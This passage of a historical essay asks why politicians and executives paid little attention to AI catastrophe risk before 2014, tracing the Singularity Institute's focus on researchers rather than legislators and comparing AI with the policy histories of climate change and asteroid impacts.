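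### Executives who knew early

Some of the people who understood the argument best were starting an AI company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Legg had written about the dangers in his doctoral dissertation, and in 2011 he told an interviewer for Less Wrong that AI was his number one risk for the century. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, where they made contact with Thiel. His venture capital firm became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Tallinn and later Musk also invested.

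The Singularity Institute hoped its conference would recruit people to the cause of safety. The founders of a leading AI company also met their first major backer there. Tallinn and Musk both presented their investments partly as a way to keep watch on a dangerous technology. They may have been sincere, but their investments also helped fund its development.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Reported prices ranged from about $400 million to $650 million, and even the lowest was more than 230 times the Singularity Institute's income for 2013. DeepMind's founders had negotiated over the risks of AI, and Google, one of the world's richest companies, reportedly promised as part of the deal to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology. But Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders could not tell what the board did.

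Some of Google's engineers had already heard the argument. At an Oxford conference in January 2011, Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as the company's lead developer of general AI, told his fellow developers to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". But Looks was one engineer speaking to specialists, and Tallinn's impression from talking to AI developers was that many didn't know about the problem.

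Dario Amodei, who later cofounded the AI company Anthropic, also heard the argument early, when he joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in May 2011. Tallinn compared working on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one that looked nothing like what people expected, and that trying to defuse it might set it off. He also suggested that Google or Facebook could soon discover something that changed everyone's ideas about intelligent machines. He doubted that anyone knew enough to help, which is close to the best reason leaders had at the time for waiting.

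### Little commercial importance, or reasons to keep quiet

Other executives may have stayed silent because the general AI that the advocates feared had no product, no customers and hardly any staff, so they would have had little business reason to discuss it. AI already mattered to some companies before 2012. Google's search engine relied on it, and Larry Page, the company's cofounder, had said in 2000 that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google. By 2012 Karnofsky could point to Google Maps, Siri and Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as familiar examples. But each of these did one kind of job, and none gave its maker any practical reason to worry about losing control.

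Companies may also have kept quiet because a firm that calls its own technology a threat to humanity invites regulation, lawsuits and awkward questions from shareholders. This could explain why Google kept its ethics board private and why Gates, while chairman of Microsoft, praised Kurzweil's forecasts without mentioning the dangers.

The timing favors the first explanation. More executives spoke after 2012, when AI began to be worth a great deal of money. If they had kept quiet mainly out of fear for their business, they should have become quieter then. Legg, a founder of DeepMind, also called AI the greatest danger of the century in his interview without any visible harm to his company. But DeepMind was little known at the time and needed to attract researchers and investors who liked big claims, so its experience may not be a good guide to a company like Microsoft. Some of those who spoke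 after 2012 may also have found that calling a technology dangerously powerful helped advertise it.

Commercial caution probably affected how executives acted on their concern more than whether they were concerned. It can explain why DeepMind's founders sought a private board instead of a public law, but not why the many executives with no AI business to protect stayed silent.

### The money since 2015

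Musk's $10 million was almost twice the Singularity Institute's income for 2010 to 2013 combined. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. MIRI took in about $59 million from 2015 through 2024. More than $25 million of that came in 2021, when donors who had grown rich from cryptocurrency made very large gifts.

Newer organizations have since overtaken the Singularity Institute. The Future of Life Institute had revenue of $21.3 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI. That grant is more than four times what the Singularity Institute took in during the four years before 2014. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists at least $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022. Not all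 of Epoch's work concerns catastrophes, so not all of this money should be counted as spending on AI risk.

MIRI took in $1.53 million in 2024, less than in 2013 even before adjusting for inflation, and covered most of its $6.5 million of spending from savings. Donors now give far more to work on the dangers of AI, but in 2024 they gave very little of it to MIRI, the first organization to ask them.

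## How much the advocates tried to reach leaders

The Singularity Institute asked wealthy people for money but seems to have asked politicians for almost nothing. Politicians may have stayed out of the debate partly because few people asked them to take part. The institute's plans and interviews describe years of research, recruiting and public education aimed at technical people. Some advocates also deliberately avoided governments.

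### Where the effort went

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists 20 tasks, none of which mentions legislators, ministries or regulators. Four concern research, including a recruiting drive with visits to universities, programming contests and the Math Olympiad. Nine concern supporters, publicity and money, including the Summit, volunteers, donors and the blog Less Wrong. The other seven are about running the organization, with items such as job descriptions and lines of credit.

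Lack of money doesn't explain why politicians were missing from the plan. Under the plan, if fundraising grew by $500,000, the institute would hire two more researchers, run a summer program for gifted young mathematicians and programmers, offer prizes for solving problems, host visiting professors and hold workshops. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (lukeprog, 2011), posted that December, executive director Luke Muehlhauser guessed that with $100 million the institute would argue its case in person to each of the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers, and offer jobs to those it convinced.

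The number of tasks in the plan can't give exact shares of effort, because the plan included work such as applying for grants, which the institute didn't really try until late 2013. But other records support the same conclusion. When Karnofsky took notes on the staff's work in February 2011, Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality. He also planned to attend a conference on general AI, hoping to make contacts for a future research team.

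The institute wanted an audience because it hoped to find researchers, donors and volunteers. By its own figures, the Summit attracted about 1,000 people and Less Wrong had over 100,000 visitors a month. Its media targets included National Public Radio and the technology site Gizmodo. In this outreach, the institute did not ask legislators for a law or a program.

The institute also gave up an indirect route to officials, who tend to trust peer-reviewed work. Its blog posts may have been the fastest way to make progress, but they gave officials very little to cite. In March 2011 Muehlhauser argued that the institute should publish in mainstream journals to look more credible and help other researchers contribute. A month later he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and began to change his mind. Journals took between four months and two years to publish a paper, reviewers disliked ideas that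 sounded weird, and more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts. He estimated that there were 30 to 40 papers that nobody had written up yet. One reader replied that outsiders saw the institute as a place where people "pontificate endlessly about the problem", and Muehlhauser agreed that it needed to make more of its research public.

In April 2013, after months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and it thought the Oxford and Cambridge institutes had a prestige it could not match. It turned to mathematics instead, partly because mathematicians can work on a clearly stated problem without believing it matters to humanity. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. This was a sensible way for an obscure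 group to win academic respect, but ministers could not tell from a mathematician's interest in a proof whether AI was dangerous.

Yudkowsky was blunter that October, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript of a meeting. He said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it." He wanted to gather people who would do the research, rather than people who would influence someone else. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the meeting, said that building safety into AI from the start would take the least technical work but "much more outreach", presumably because somebody would have to persuade AI developers to design their systems differently. Yudkowsky's strategy made sense if MIRI or a like-minded group was going to build the first superhuman AI, but if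 a company or an army was going to do so, somebody would have to influence them.

### Reasons for keeping away from governments

Yudkowsky was wary of politicians before the institute existed, when he had very different aims. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he wanted to build a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably 2005, before anyone could wipe out humanity with nanotechnology. His conditions for the safest path included "no interference from politicians". He worried about "crippling legislation", discussed moving the project to Australia or China to escape it, and thought it might be best if the singularity never became a public policy issue. He also considered the design of the AI's goals an engineering question, and wrote that if people treated it as a political one, the government and every television commentator could claim a say.

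Yudkowsky later marked much of this plan as obsolete, and within a few years he feared the kind of AI he had wanted to hurry along. Someone trying to build AI before regulators can act has an obvious reason to avoid them, but someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want their help. So the plan can explain how the habit of avoiding politics began, but not why it lasted.

He also had practical reasons. He believed that a charity would lose its tax status if it lobbied, and he thought the advocates might need a separate organization "the first time we want to talk to a Congressperson". American law in fact allows charities a limited amount of lobbying, and explaining a danger to a legislator without taking a position on a particular bill generally does not count as lobbying. He also thought most of the famous people he wanted would not respond if he wrote to them directly, so he planned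 to publish articles and wait for them to get in touch.

In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2006) contrasted strategies that need majority support with "local" ones, which a small group with enough talent and money can carry out. He warned that political movements take enormous effort and that history books mostly record the few that had an impact. He thought raising $100 million would be hard, but much easier than changing politics around the world. That comparison is fair for a global ban on dangerous AI, but much less convincing for a few government research grants, which would not have needed a mass movement.

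Fear of a military race was a more specific reason. In August 2012 a Reddit user asked Muehlhauser whether the institute had approached the military, which looked like a good source of money and talent. He answered that the institute might convince the armed forces or the National Security Agency that $2 trillion, well managed, could produce general AI within a couple of decades. The government might then spend the money and ignore safety "in order to beat China in an AI arms race". The Foundational Research Institute (2013), a small research group, thought international cooperation could be important for making AI safer, but it was reluctant to discuss arms races too openly "lest we accelerate the race".

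The worry was reasonable, because advocates wanted officials to believe that AI would be both very powerful and very dangerous, and an official who accepted only the first part would want to build it. But the same was true of investors, and the institute courted them anyway at its Summits. Muehlhauser told the Reddit users that raising awareness could help keep companies from putting speed before safety. Fear of a race is a good reason not to pitch AI to generals, but a much weaker reason to avoid a legislature's science committee.

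There is less direct evidence that advocates feared making AI a partisan issue. Members of Less Wrong generally kept party politics out of their discussions because they thought people reason badly once they have taken sides. In 2013 one member recalled that Google's cofounder Sergey Brin had found politicians thoughtful but thought they spent 90 percent of their effort fighting the other party. This member suggested giving AI to a boring government department full of people with technical doctorates. Another member had argued that the community would have to deal with politics eventually, since the whole world would not listen to the institute just because it had built a safe AI.

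### Fear of the public's reaction

Advocates also worried about what would happen to the argument once it reached a mass audience. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that many publishers thought the public wanted only "simplified good-guy bad-guy conflicts", and that the full set of ideas would send some readers "screaming into the night". He proposed short introductory articles that could leave things out, as long as readers who later read the full story would not feel lied to.

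Muehlhauser's Reddit session, which drew more than 2,000 comments, shows the kind of attention publicity could bring. People asked about the *Terminator* films and sex robots. When one user said that *The Matrix* now seemed a realistic prediction, Muehlhauser replied that using humans as batteries was a terrible idea and that it would be "much better for AIs to destroy the human threat".

But people could also grasp the main point quickly. After reading that a superhuman AI might use people's atoms for something else, another user asked, "Shouldn't we be steering away from this kind of entity, perhaps?" A government could have taken up that question. Muehlhauser agreed and said this was why safety research had to outpace research on making AI more capable, but he did not suggest writing to a legislator. He also said that the institute, which had been operating for twelve years, might "finally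 get around to" making a short explanatory video or infographic in 2013 if it had the money.

Others thought the problem was who spoke for the cause. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a forum post, objected to Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". It argued that claims like this put people off existential risk, including some who only feared being associated with such claims. This is an argument for better spokespeople rather than silence.

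*Self-improving AGI*, another forum post, came closer to doing so. It suggested that talking openly was harmless for now because outsiders took the subject for science fiction. Other advocates were frustrated by this dismissive attitude, but the post treated it as a form of protection. Once the technology looked real, people might feel threatened and get in the way of building a safe AI, so advocates might have to reconsider speaking in public. But one post asking a question does not show that the institute had such a policy.

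### Early exceptions

Some people did approach governments or call on them to act. Joy wanted inspections, Hibbard wanted regulation, and Kurzweil and Peterson testified to Congress in 2003. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute presented a paper on arms control and superhuman AI in 2009, but at a conference on computing and philosophy, where the audience probably included few diplomats. Rees, who helped found the Cambridge center in 2012, had been a legislator since 2005 as a member of the House of Lords.

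The advocates may also have had private conversations with officials, which a strategic plan would not record. The Oxford researchers, who had a famous university behind them, may have had more of these than the Singularity Institute did. Still, the institute's 2011 plan does not mention Brad Sherman, who would have been an obvious person to call.

### What ControlAI's campaign can show

A later campaign offers partial evidence of what direct requests can achieve. In late 2024, ControlAI, a London campaign group, began writing to British parliamentarians it had no connection with. It asked for meetings, and then for signatures on a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. According to an early account, it obtained about 60 meetings and 20 signatures. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

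The campaign was somewhat harder than these figures suggest. Parliamentarians who agree to meet a stranger about AI are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the message, and signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law. Some signatories might also have spoken out without prompting, since AI had been front-page news for two years. Even so, a group with no personal introduction got dozens of legislators to meet and discuss possible human extinction, and a good number of them then took a public position.

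The same approach would probably have gone much worse in 2008. A parliamentarian in 2024 could try ChatGPT before the meeting and read public warnings from some of the world's best-known AI researchers. The British government had already hosted an international summit on AI safety and promised legislation on the most powerful systems, so signatories were partly asking it to keep that promise. In 2008 a parliamentarian would have had nothing like ChatGPT to try, and most of the experts they might have consulted would have been reassuring. The message would have come from an organization called the Singularity Institute, without a proposal for a law.

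The institute does not seem to have run a campaign of such letters, so nobody knows how many meetings one would have brought. It could have afforded one even on its small budget, since a few hundred letters would have taken one employee a month or two. A letter asking an ordinary member of Parliament to support safety research was very unlikely to start an arms race. One interested member could have put a question to a minister or suggested a witness to a committee. If members had refused and explained why, the advocates would have learned which part of their argument politicians did not accept.

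## Comparison with climate change and asteroid impacts

Scientists who worried about climate change and asteroids took their warnings to officials, and governments eventually gave both problems staff and money. But the first climate treaty came 34 years after the first good measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and people laughed at the asteroid warnings for a long time. *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, Muehlhauser's 2013 post on Less Wrong, listed both problems among the cases that might show how leaders would respond to AI.

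### From Keeling's measurements to a treaty

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius suggested that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the climate. For the next sixty years nobody measured the gas well enough to know how fast it was rising. In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling and his colleagues began nearly continuous measurements near the top of Mauna Loa in Hawaii and at the South Pole, far from anything that could contaminate the samples. They took about 15,000 measurements in five years. Carbon dioxide rose by 1.36 percent, and fuel records showed that about half of the carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas was staying in the air.

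These results appeared in the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965). Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* (2015) calls it the first official warning on the subject from scientists to policymakers. President Lyndon Johnson had already mentioned rising carbon dioxide in one sentence of a message to Congress that February. Appell (2015), in *Special Message to the Congress on Conservation and Restoration of Natural Beauty*, traces the remark to the committee's report, but the report came out nine months later, so Johnson's staff must have seen early drafts or heard about the problem some other way.

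The committee expected about 25 percent more carbon dioxide by 2000, which might warm the surface by between 0.6°C and 4°C. It called the burning of fossil fuels a "vast geophysical experiment" and thought the results could harm people. But it admitted that nobody could yet make a useful prediction. The world had cooled by about 0.1°C between 1940 and 1960, when emissions were growing fastest. The committee's main idea for a remedy was to scatter reflective particles on the ocean, for perhaps $500 million a year. It did not suggest burning less fuel.

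The warning about carbon dioxide took up 23 pages in an appendix to a report on every kind of pollution, so it was about as easy to overlook as the clause on AI in the nanotechnology law of 2003. But the advisers also asked the US Weather Bureau to keep measuring carbon dioxide for at least several decades, so officials who ignored the appendix would still get a new and higher number every year.

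In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how reliable predictions of warming were. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days that July. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues), covers only what would happen to the climate if carbon dioxide doubled, not how much fuel people would burn.

 The physics came down to a short calculation. Doubling the gas traps about 4 extra watts of heat for every square meter of the Earth's surface, and the planet then warms until it sheds the same amount to space:

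warming = 4 / λ

Here λ is how many extra watts per square meter the Earth sheds for each degree of warming. If nothing else changed, λ would be about 3.3 and the warming about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more moisture, which traps more heat and so lowers λ. The group's best estimate was 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.3. Charney and his colleagues searched for an overlooked effect that could make the warming negligible and found none.

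When Charney's group assessed global warming in 1979, temperature records going back to the 1880s showed no definitive trend, according to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science*. The group thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to hide the warming for decades, and the foreword to its report warned that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". People worried about AI later made a similar argument, but Charney's group could explain what would cause the delay and roughly how long it would last.

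Expert agreement did not immediately lead to action. In 1983 another Academy report, *Changing Climate*, assessed the problem thoroughly but recommended no immediate change in US energy policy, so politicians who wanted to wait could cite it. Historians have since argued over whether its chairman, William Nierenberg, played down the danger, and his son co-wrote a defence of the report (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010).

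The breakthrough for climate change came in 1988. James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute, had testified to Congress in 1987 but received little press coverage, according to *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)*, an encyclopedia article. He testified again on June 23, 1988, during a severe drought. Senator Tim Wirth later said he had scheduled the hearing for a time of year when Washington was usually very hot.

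Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, told senators that the world was almost 0.4°C warmer than its 1950 to 1980 average. He put the chance of so large a rise happening by accident at about 1 percent, so he was 99 percent confident that the warming was real. He also argued that its size and pattern matched what the greenhouse effect should produce, and said he had a "high degree of confidence" in that cause. Reporters conflated the two claims. The Associated Press, in a story it republished in 2018, wrote that Hansen saw only a 1 percent chance of being wrong about the cause. It correctly reported that he would not blame the 1988 drought on global warming, but Craig (2008) wrote that Hansen had been 99 percent certain pollution was causing droughts.

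Craig also recounts that, within weeks, several members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised international action.

That September, Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and a former chemist, gave a speech on the subject to the Royal Society. In the text published in Policy Options, she warned that people might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". Her staff had counted on television crews to light the hall, but none came and she read by candlelight, according to the archive's notes to *Speech to the Royal Society (climate change)*. In *MT's private files for 1988*, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation writes that she was looking for new issues that voters might care about once they worried less about the economy.

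Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) the same year, to review the science for governments. It published its first report in 1990, and the UN General Assembly then decided to negotiate a treaty, according to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023). In June 1992, countries began signing the UN climate convention, which set no binding limits on emissions.

### How the delays compare

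The warnings about AI are also older than the Singularity Institute. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote that a machine that could design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

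The table shows the number of years from several possible starting points to three later events. For climate change, these are the Charney report, Thatcher's speech and the UN convention. For AI, they are a 2023 statement on extinction signed by hundreds of researchers and other public figures, the British prime minister's speech that year about losing control of AI, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

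| Starting point | Years to a broad expert statement | Years to a major speech by a head of government | Years to a treaty or binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate: Arrhenius, 1896 | 83 | 92 | 96 |
| Climate: Keeling's measurements, 1958 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Climate: presidential advisers, 1965 | 14 | 23 | 27 |
| AI: Turing, 1951 | 72 | 72 | 73 |
| AI: Good, 1965 | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| AI: Joy and the Singularity Institute, 2000 | 23 | 23 | 24 |

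Leaders took more than twice as long to respond to AI as to climate change if the count starts with Turing and Keeling, but about the same time if it starts with Joy's essay and the 1965 report.

The later starting points seem fairer. Turing, Good and Arrhenius each published a striking idea but did not campaign for governments to act on it, and Arrhenius even thought a warmer world would be pleasant. By contrast, Joy asked for limits on research, and the president's advisers asked for decades of measurements. Counting from those requests, the end of 2013 corresponds to 1978 for climate change, a year before the Charney report and ten years before Hansen's testimony. Leaders' silence on AI up to that point was therefore not unusually long.

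But climate research had government support long before prime ministers gave speeches about climate change. In 1978, 13 years after the advisers' report, Congress passed the National Climate Program Act, which set up a federal research program. The US government had no program on AI risk in 2013, 13 years after Joy's essay. Although AI risk was not far behind climate change in speeches, it was well behind in the routine research that supported them.

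The comparison also depends on the choice of end points. Climate change had a leader's statement in 1965 if one sentence from a president counts, and AI had one in 2003, three years after Joy's essay, if a clause in a law counts. The expert statements also differ in strength, because Charney's group had checked calculations, whereas the signatories of the 2023 AI statement expressed a judgment that many of their colleagues rejected.

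### What helped climate change

Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide gave officials a number that rose every year and that other laboratories could check. People worried about AI had a similar trend in Moore's law, but they had no calculation like Charney's, which estimated how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Nobody could say how much computing power would produce a superintelligence, or how likely such a machine was to harm people.

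Charney's calculation also made disagreement more useful. If a skeptic argued that clouds would cool the planet and that λ was therefore larger than 1.3, other scientists could try to measure the effect. AI researchers often disagreed about whether the question of superintelligence made sense at all, and a government could not have narrowed that disagreement by paying for better instruments.

Climate scientists also had a respected body to speak for them. In 1979 the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences a single question about climate, and a group of experts led by Charney gave a direct answer within months. The IPCC later did the same for many governments at once. Congress got no answer about AI from the Academy after 2003, probably because of how it had worded the request. AI was one of six topics given to a committee whose expertise was mostly in other subjects. The nearest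 equivalent for AI before 2014 was the AAAI panel, which mostly reassured people.

Visible harm is a weaker explanation than it first seems. The drought of 1988 helped Hansen get attention, but he told the senators that nobody could blame any particular drought on the greenhouse effect. His model instead projected that the chance of a hot summer in Washington would rise from 33 percent to between 55 and 70 percent in the 1990s. The drought let people imagine the danger, though it was not clear evidence of it. In Downs's theory, public attention needs a dramatic event, but that event does not have to be an early case of the disaster. A startling but harmless achievement by a machine could have drawn attention to AI risk in a similar way.

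Environmental groups already existed when the evidence for global warming emerged. The Conservation Foundation had warned as early as 1963 that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the world by 4°C, as Appell notes. Hansen and Michael Oppenheimer, a physicist from the Environmental Defense Fund, were both witnesses at the 1988 hearing. The fund had six offices across the United States, according to the letterhead on *Testimony of Dr. Michael Oppenheimer* (Oppenheimer, 1988). Groups like this had won laws on air and water pollution in the 1970s, and they had members, lawyers and allies in Congress. They could take on global warming as one more kind of pollution. No established movement could have adopted AI risk so easily, because groups that worked on privacy or workers' rights had other complaints about computers, and arms-control groups were occupied with nuclear weapons.

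### Organized opposition and AI's advantages

Climate policy had powerful opponents once it became a real possibility. In 1989 oil, coal, car and other companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding limits on emissions and emphasized uncertainty in the science. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or require cuts from rich countries without similar commitments from poorer ones. The coalition was not the only reason for that vote, since many senators had their own concerns, such as jobs in their states. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty with binding emissions targets, but never ratified it.

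The industry coalition formed after Hansen's testimony and Thatcher's speech, so it explains why strong laws were slow to follow but does little to explain why leaders took until 1988 to speak. Organized opposition explains even less about AI before 2014. No group of companies was lobbying against AI safety laws, because hardly anyone was proposing any. If industry opposition were the main obstacle to getting a danger on the agenda, AI risk should have got there more easily than climate change.

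AI risk had other advantages over climate change as a political cause. Its advocates mostly wanted research grants, whereas slowing climate change meant changing how people heated their homes and traveled. Few companies and laboratories were trying to build general AI, while billions of people burned fuel. AI also threatened leaders personally. Muehlhauser's post outlines, without endorsing, the argument that selfishness would push people to reduce AI risk but might not push them to slow climate change, because a rich country can adapt to warmer weather but nobody could buy protection from a hostile superintelligence.

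That last argument is only partly right. A company that slowed down for safety would face the same free-rider problem as a polluter, and a personal threat motivates only people who believe it is real. Most of AI risk's advantages would have mattered once leaders were deciding what to do, but climate scientists' advantages helped earlier, when leaders were deciding whether there was a problem.

### Asteroids and the "giggle factor"

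Asteroid impacts are a closer comparison in some ways, because they are rare, could end civilization and sound like the plot of a film. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about six miles wide had wiped out the dinosaurs, which suggested that another impact could do similar damage. Their evidence was a thin layer of rock at Gubbio in Italy that was rich in iridium, a metal much more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust.

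The astronomer Clark Chapman took part in many of the later events and described them in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998).

In 1981 NASA held a workshop in Colorado on the danger of asteroid impacts, but its chairman, the geologist Gene Shoemaker, was too busy to finish the report, and NASA never published it. In 1988 the organizers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a summary by Chapman and his colleague David Morrison, partly because they feared that discussing a present danger would distract from the extinction of the dinosaurs, though they eventually allowed a poster. The journal *Science* later declined to send an article by the two men out for review. Chapman had a stake in these decisions and may have felt slighted, but they show that scientific gatekeepers also held up warnings about dangers other than AI.

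The astronomers then briefed congressional staff, which the Singularity Institute seems never to have done. After they published a book about cosmic disasters in 1989, Morrison briefed about 25 staff members. One of them, Terry Dawson, worked for Representative George Brown and kept the subject under discussion in the House for years. The professional society of aerospace engineers also lobbied Congress. In September 1990 Brown's committee told NASA to carry out two studies, one on finding dangerous asteroids faster and one on deflecting or destroying them.

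*The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992) proposed six telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years, at a total cost of about $300 million, they would find about 90 percent of the asteroids wider than one kilometer that cross the Earth's orbit. According to NASA, this would have taken several centuries at the rate astronomers were then working.

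In an article excerpted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), NASA's Don Yeomans recalled that when somebody mentioned the danger of asteroid impacts, people "would laugh and say, 'Yeah, when was the last time?'" When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids in a speech, columnists and comedians made fun of him. The second study made matters worse because its closed-door workshop included weapons scientists who had worked on missile defense, and newspapers suspected them of looking for a new enemy after the Cold War. Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, wanted to practice by deflecting an asteroid with a nuclear explosion.

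NASA distanced itself from the issue, sending Congress short, weakened versions of the two reports in 1993 and issuing no press releases. The roughly $1.5 million it had reportedly set aside for searches shrank to less than $500,000. Thirteen years after the Alvarez paper, work on asteroid impacts had a plan and a few supporters in Congress but very little money.

In 1993 Gene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet orbiting Jupiter. Its fragments hit the planet in July 1994 and left dark spots as large as the Earth, visible through backyard telescopes. Chapman thinks the subject might have languished without these impacts. Before the last fragment struck, Congress asked NASA for a detailed plan. But the effect didn't last. Gene Shoemaker's committee took nearly a year to propose a ten-year search for about $60 million. NASA advised against starting it because its budget was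 under pressure, and Congress held no hearing on the report.

In March 1998, a false alarm revived the plan to search for near-Earth asteroids. Astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, then withdrew the warning a day later. Two films about impacts came out that summer. At a House hearing in May, NASA committed itself to finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometer within ten years. The agency had already doubled its search budget to $3 million a year, according to its summary of the hearing, *Asteroids* (1998).

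Two of the congressmen at that hearing, Dana Rohrabacher and Ralph Hall, also took part in the 2003 nanotechnology hearing. Rohrabacher, who was later impatient with critics of nanotechnology, chaired the asteroid hearing and scolded NASA for spending too little. Hall said the hearing was a waste of time unless it led to action, and that "if it is money we need to know how much". The two told each witness to write a two-page plan, and Chapman sent his in less than three weeks. So a politician who disliked alarmists could still be enthusiastic about preventing a catastrophe when someone could tell him what to fund.

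Astronomers still faced ridicule after the asteroid search program began. In 2000, the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that they were still complaining about the "giggle factor" and that the search was years behind schedule. Morrison told Congress in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that astronomers had found more than half of the large objects. NASA announced in 2011 that it had found more than 90 percent of them, about three years late. Ridicule evidently slowed the work and embarrassed its supporters, but it did not prevent a program once Congress had a specific one to support.

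The program was also small. Its budget of $3 million a year in 1998 was a little more than three times the Singularity Institute's income in 2010. A government could have made a similar start on AI risk for the price of a few university research groups.

### What the asteroid search had that AI risk lacked

Astronomers could calculate the odds of an asteroid impact. They counted craters on the Moon and dated its surfaces using rocks from the Apollo missions to work out how often large objects had struck. They also counted near-Earth asteroids through telescopes and estimated how many remained undiscovered. By 2002 they estimated that between 900 and 1,300 of these asteroids were wider than one kilometer.

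A simplified example shows how such figures become a personal risk. Suppose that an impact large enough to ruin harvests worldwide happens once every 300,000 years and kills a quarter of humanity. Each person's chance of dying from one in a given year is then

1/300,000 × 1/4 = 1/1,200,000.

Morrison estimated a person's annual risk of dying from an asteroid impact at about 1 in a million, which is roughly 1 in 10,000 or a little less over a lifetime. Chapman gave a figure of 1 in 20,000 in his testimony, and one congressman noticed that this matched the risk of dying in a plane crash. The risk from tornadoes was only 1 in 60,000, according to a list of comparisons published by the Southwest Research Institute. The harm from a large impact was much less certain than its frequency, but legislators could compare asteroids with dangers they already paid to prevent.

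The most-cited AI authors later gave an average estimate of 8 percent for an AI catastrophe. This was hundreds of times higher than the estimate for an asteroid impact, but it was not based on data comparable to crater counts. The asteroid estimate was very small, but its clear method made it more useful to officials than a large estimate without one would have been.

The astronomers could also propose a cheap first step that almost everyone accepted, which was to search for large asteroids. Asteroids keep to predictable orbits, so once astronomers find one they can usually say decades ahead whether it will hit the Earth. Finding 90 percent of the large ones would cut the danger from unknown large asteroids by a factor of ten, and anyone could check the search's progress. The astronomer Carl Sagan feared that technology for pushing asteroids away could also push one toward the Earth, and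 he even wondered whether searching was wise, in case the military overreacted. But Sagan and Ostro (1994) still thought that assessing the danger was well worth the small cost.

Sagan's worry resembles Muehlhauser's fear that telling the armed forces about powerful AI could start a race to build it. The astronomers could separate the harmless part of the work from the dangerous part by asking for telescopes first and leaving Teller's bombs for later. AI researchers might similarly have started with the AAAI panel's suggestion of more research on verifying how complex systems behave, which would have been cheap and would not have helped anyone much to build a superintelligence. But nobody could have said when 90 percent of the problem would be solved, and the advocates disagreed about which research would help.

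Asteroids were clearly NASA's responsibility. The agency was unenthusiastic, and the official in charge of space science thought the searches competed with the basic research he preferred. But NASA had astronomers and telescopes, and Congress knew whom to blame when the searches fell behind. For AI, Congress would have had to choose between agencies that funded computer science mainly to make computers more capable and agencies that knew little about the field. NASA's example suggests that a reluctant agency can still do the work if legislators keep asking about it. Brown and Dawson did that for years, and Rohrabacher later took over. Sherman had no comparable group of allies on AI.

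Governments continued to pay more attention to asteroids than to AI. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey that first appeared in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) judged international arrangements for finding and tracking asteroids reasonably good and called the development of human-level AI "ungoverned". The asteroid program kept growing, and Congress set a new goal of finding 90 percent of objects wider than 140 meters by 2020. NASA missed the deadline but is building a space telescope that should meet the goal within 10 to 12 years, according to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*.

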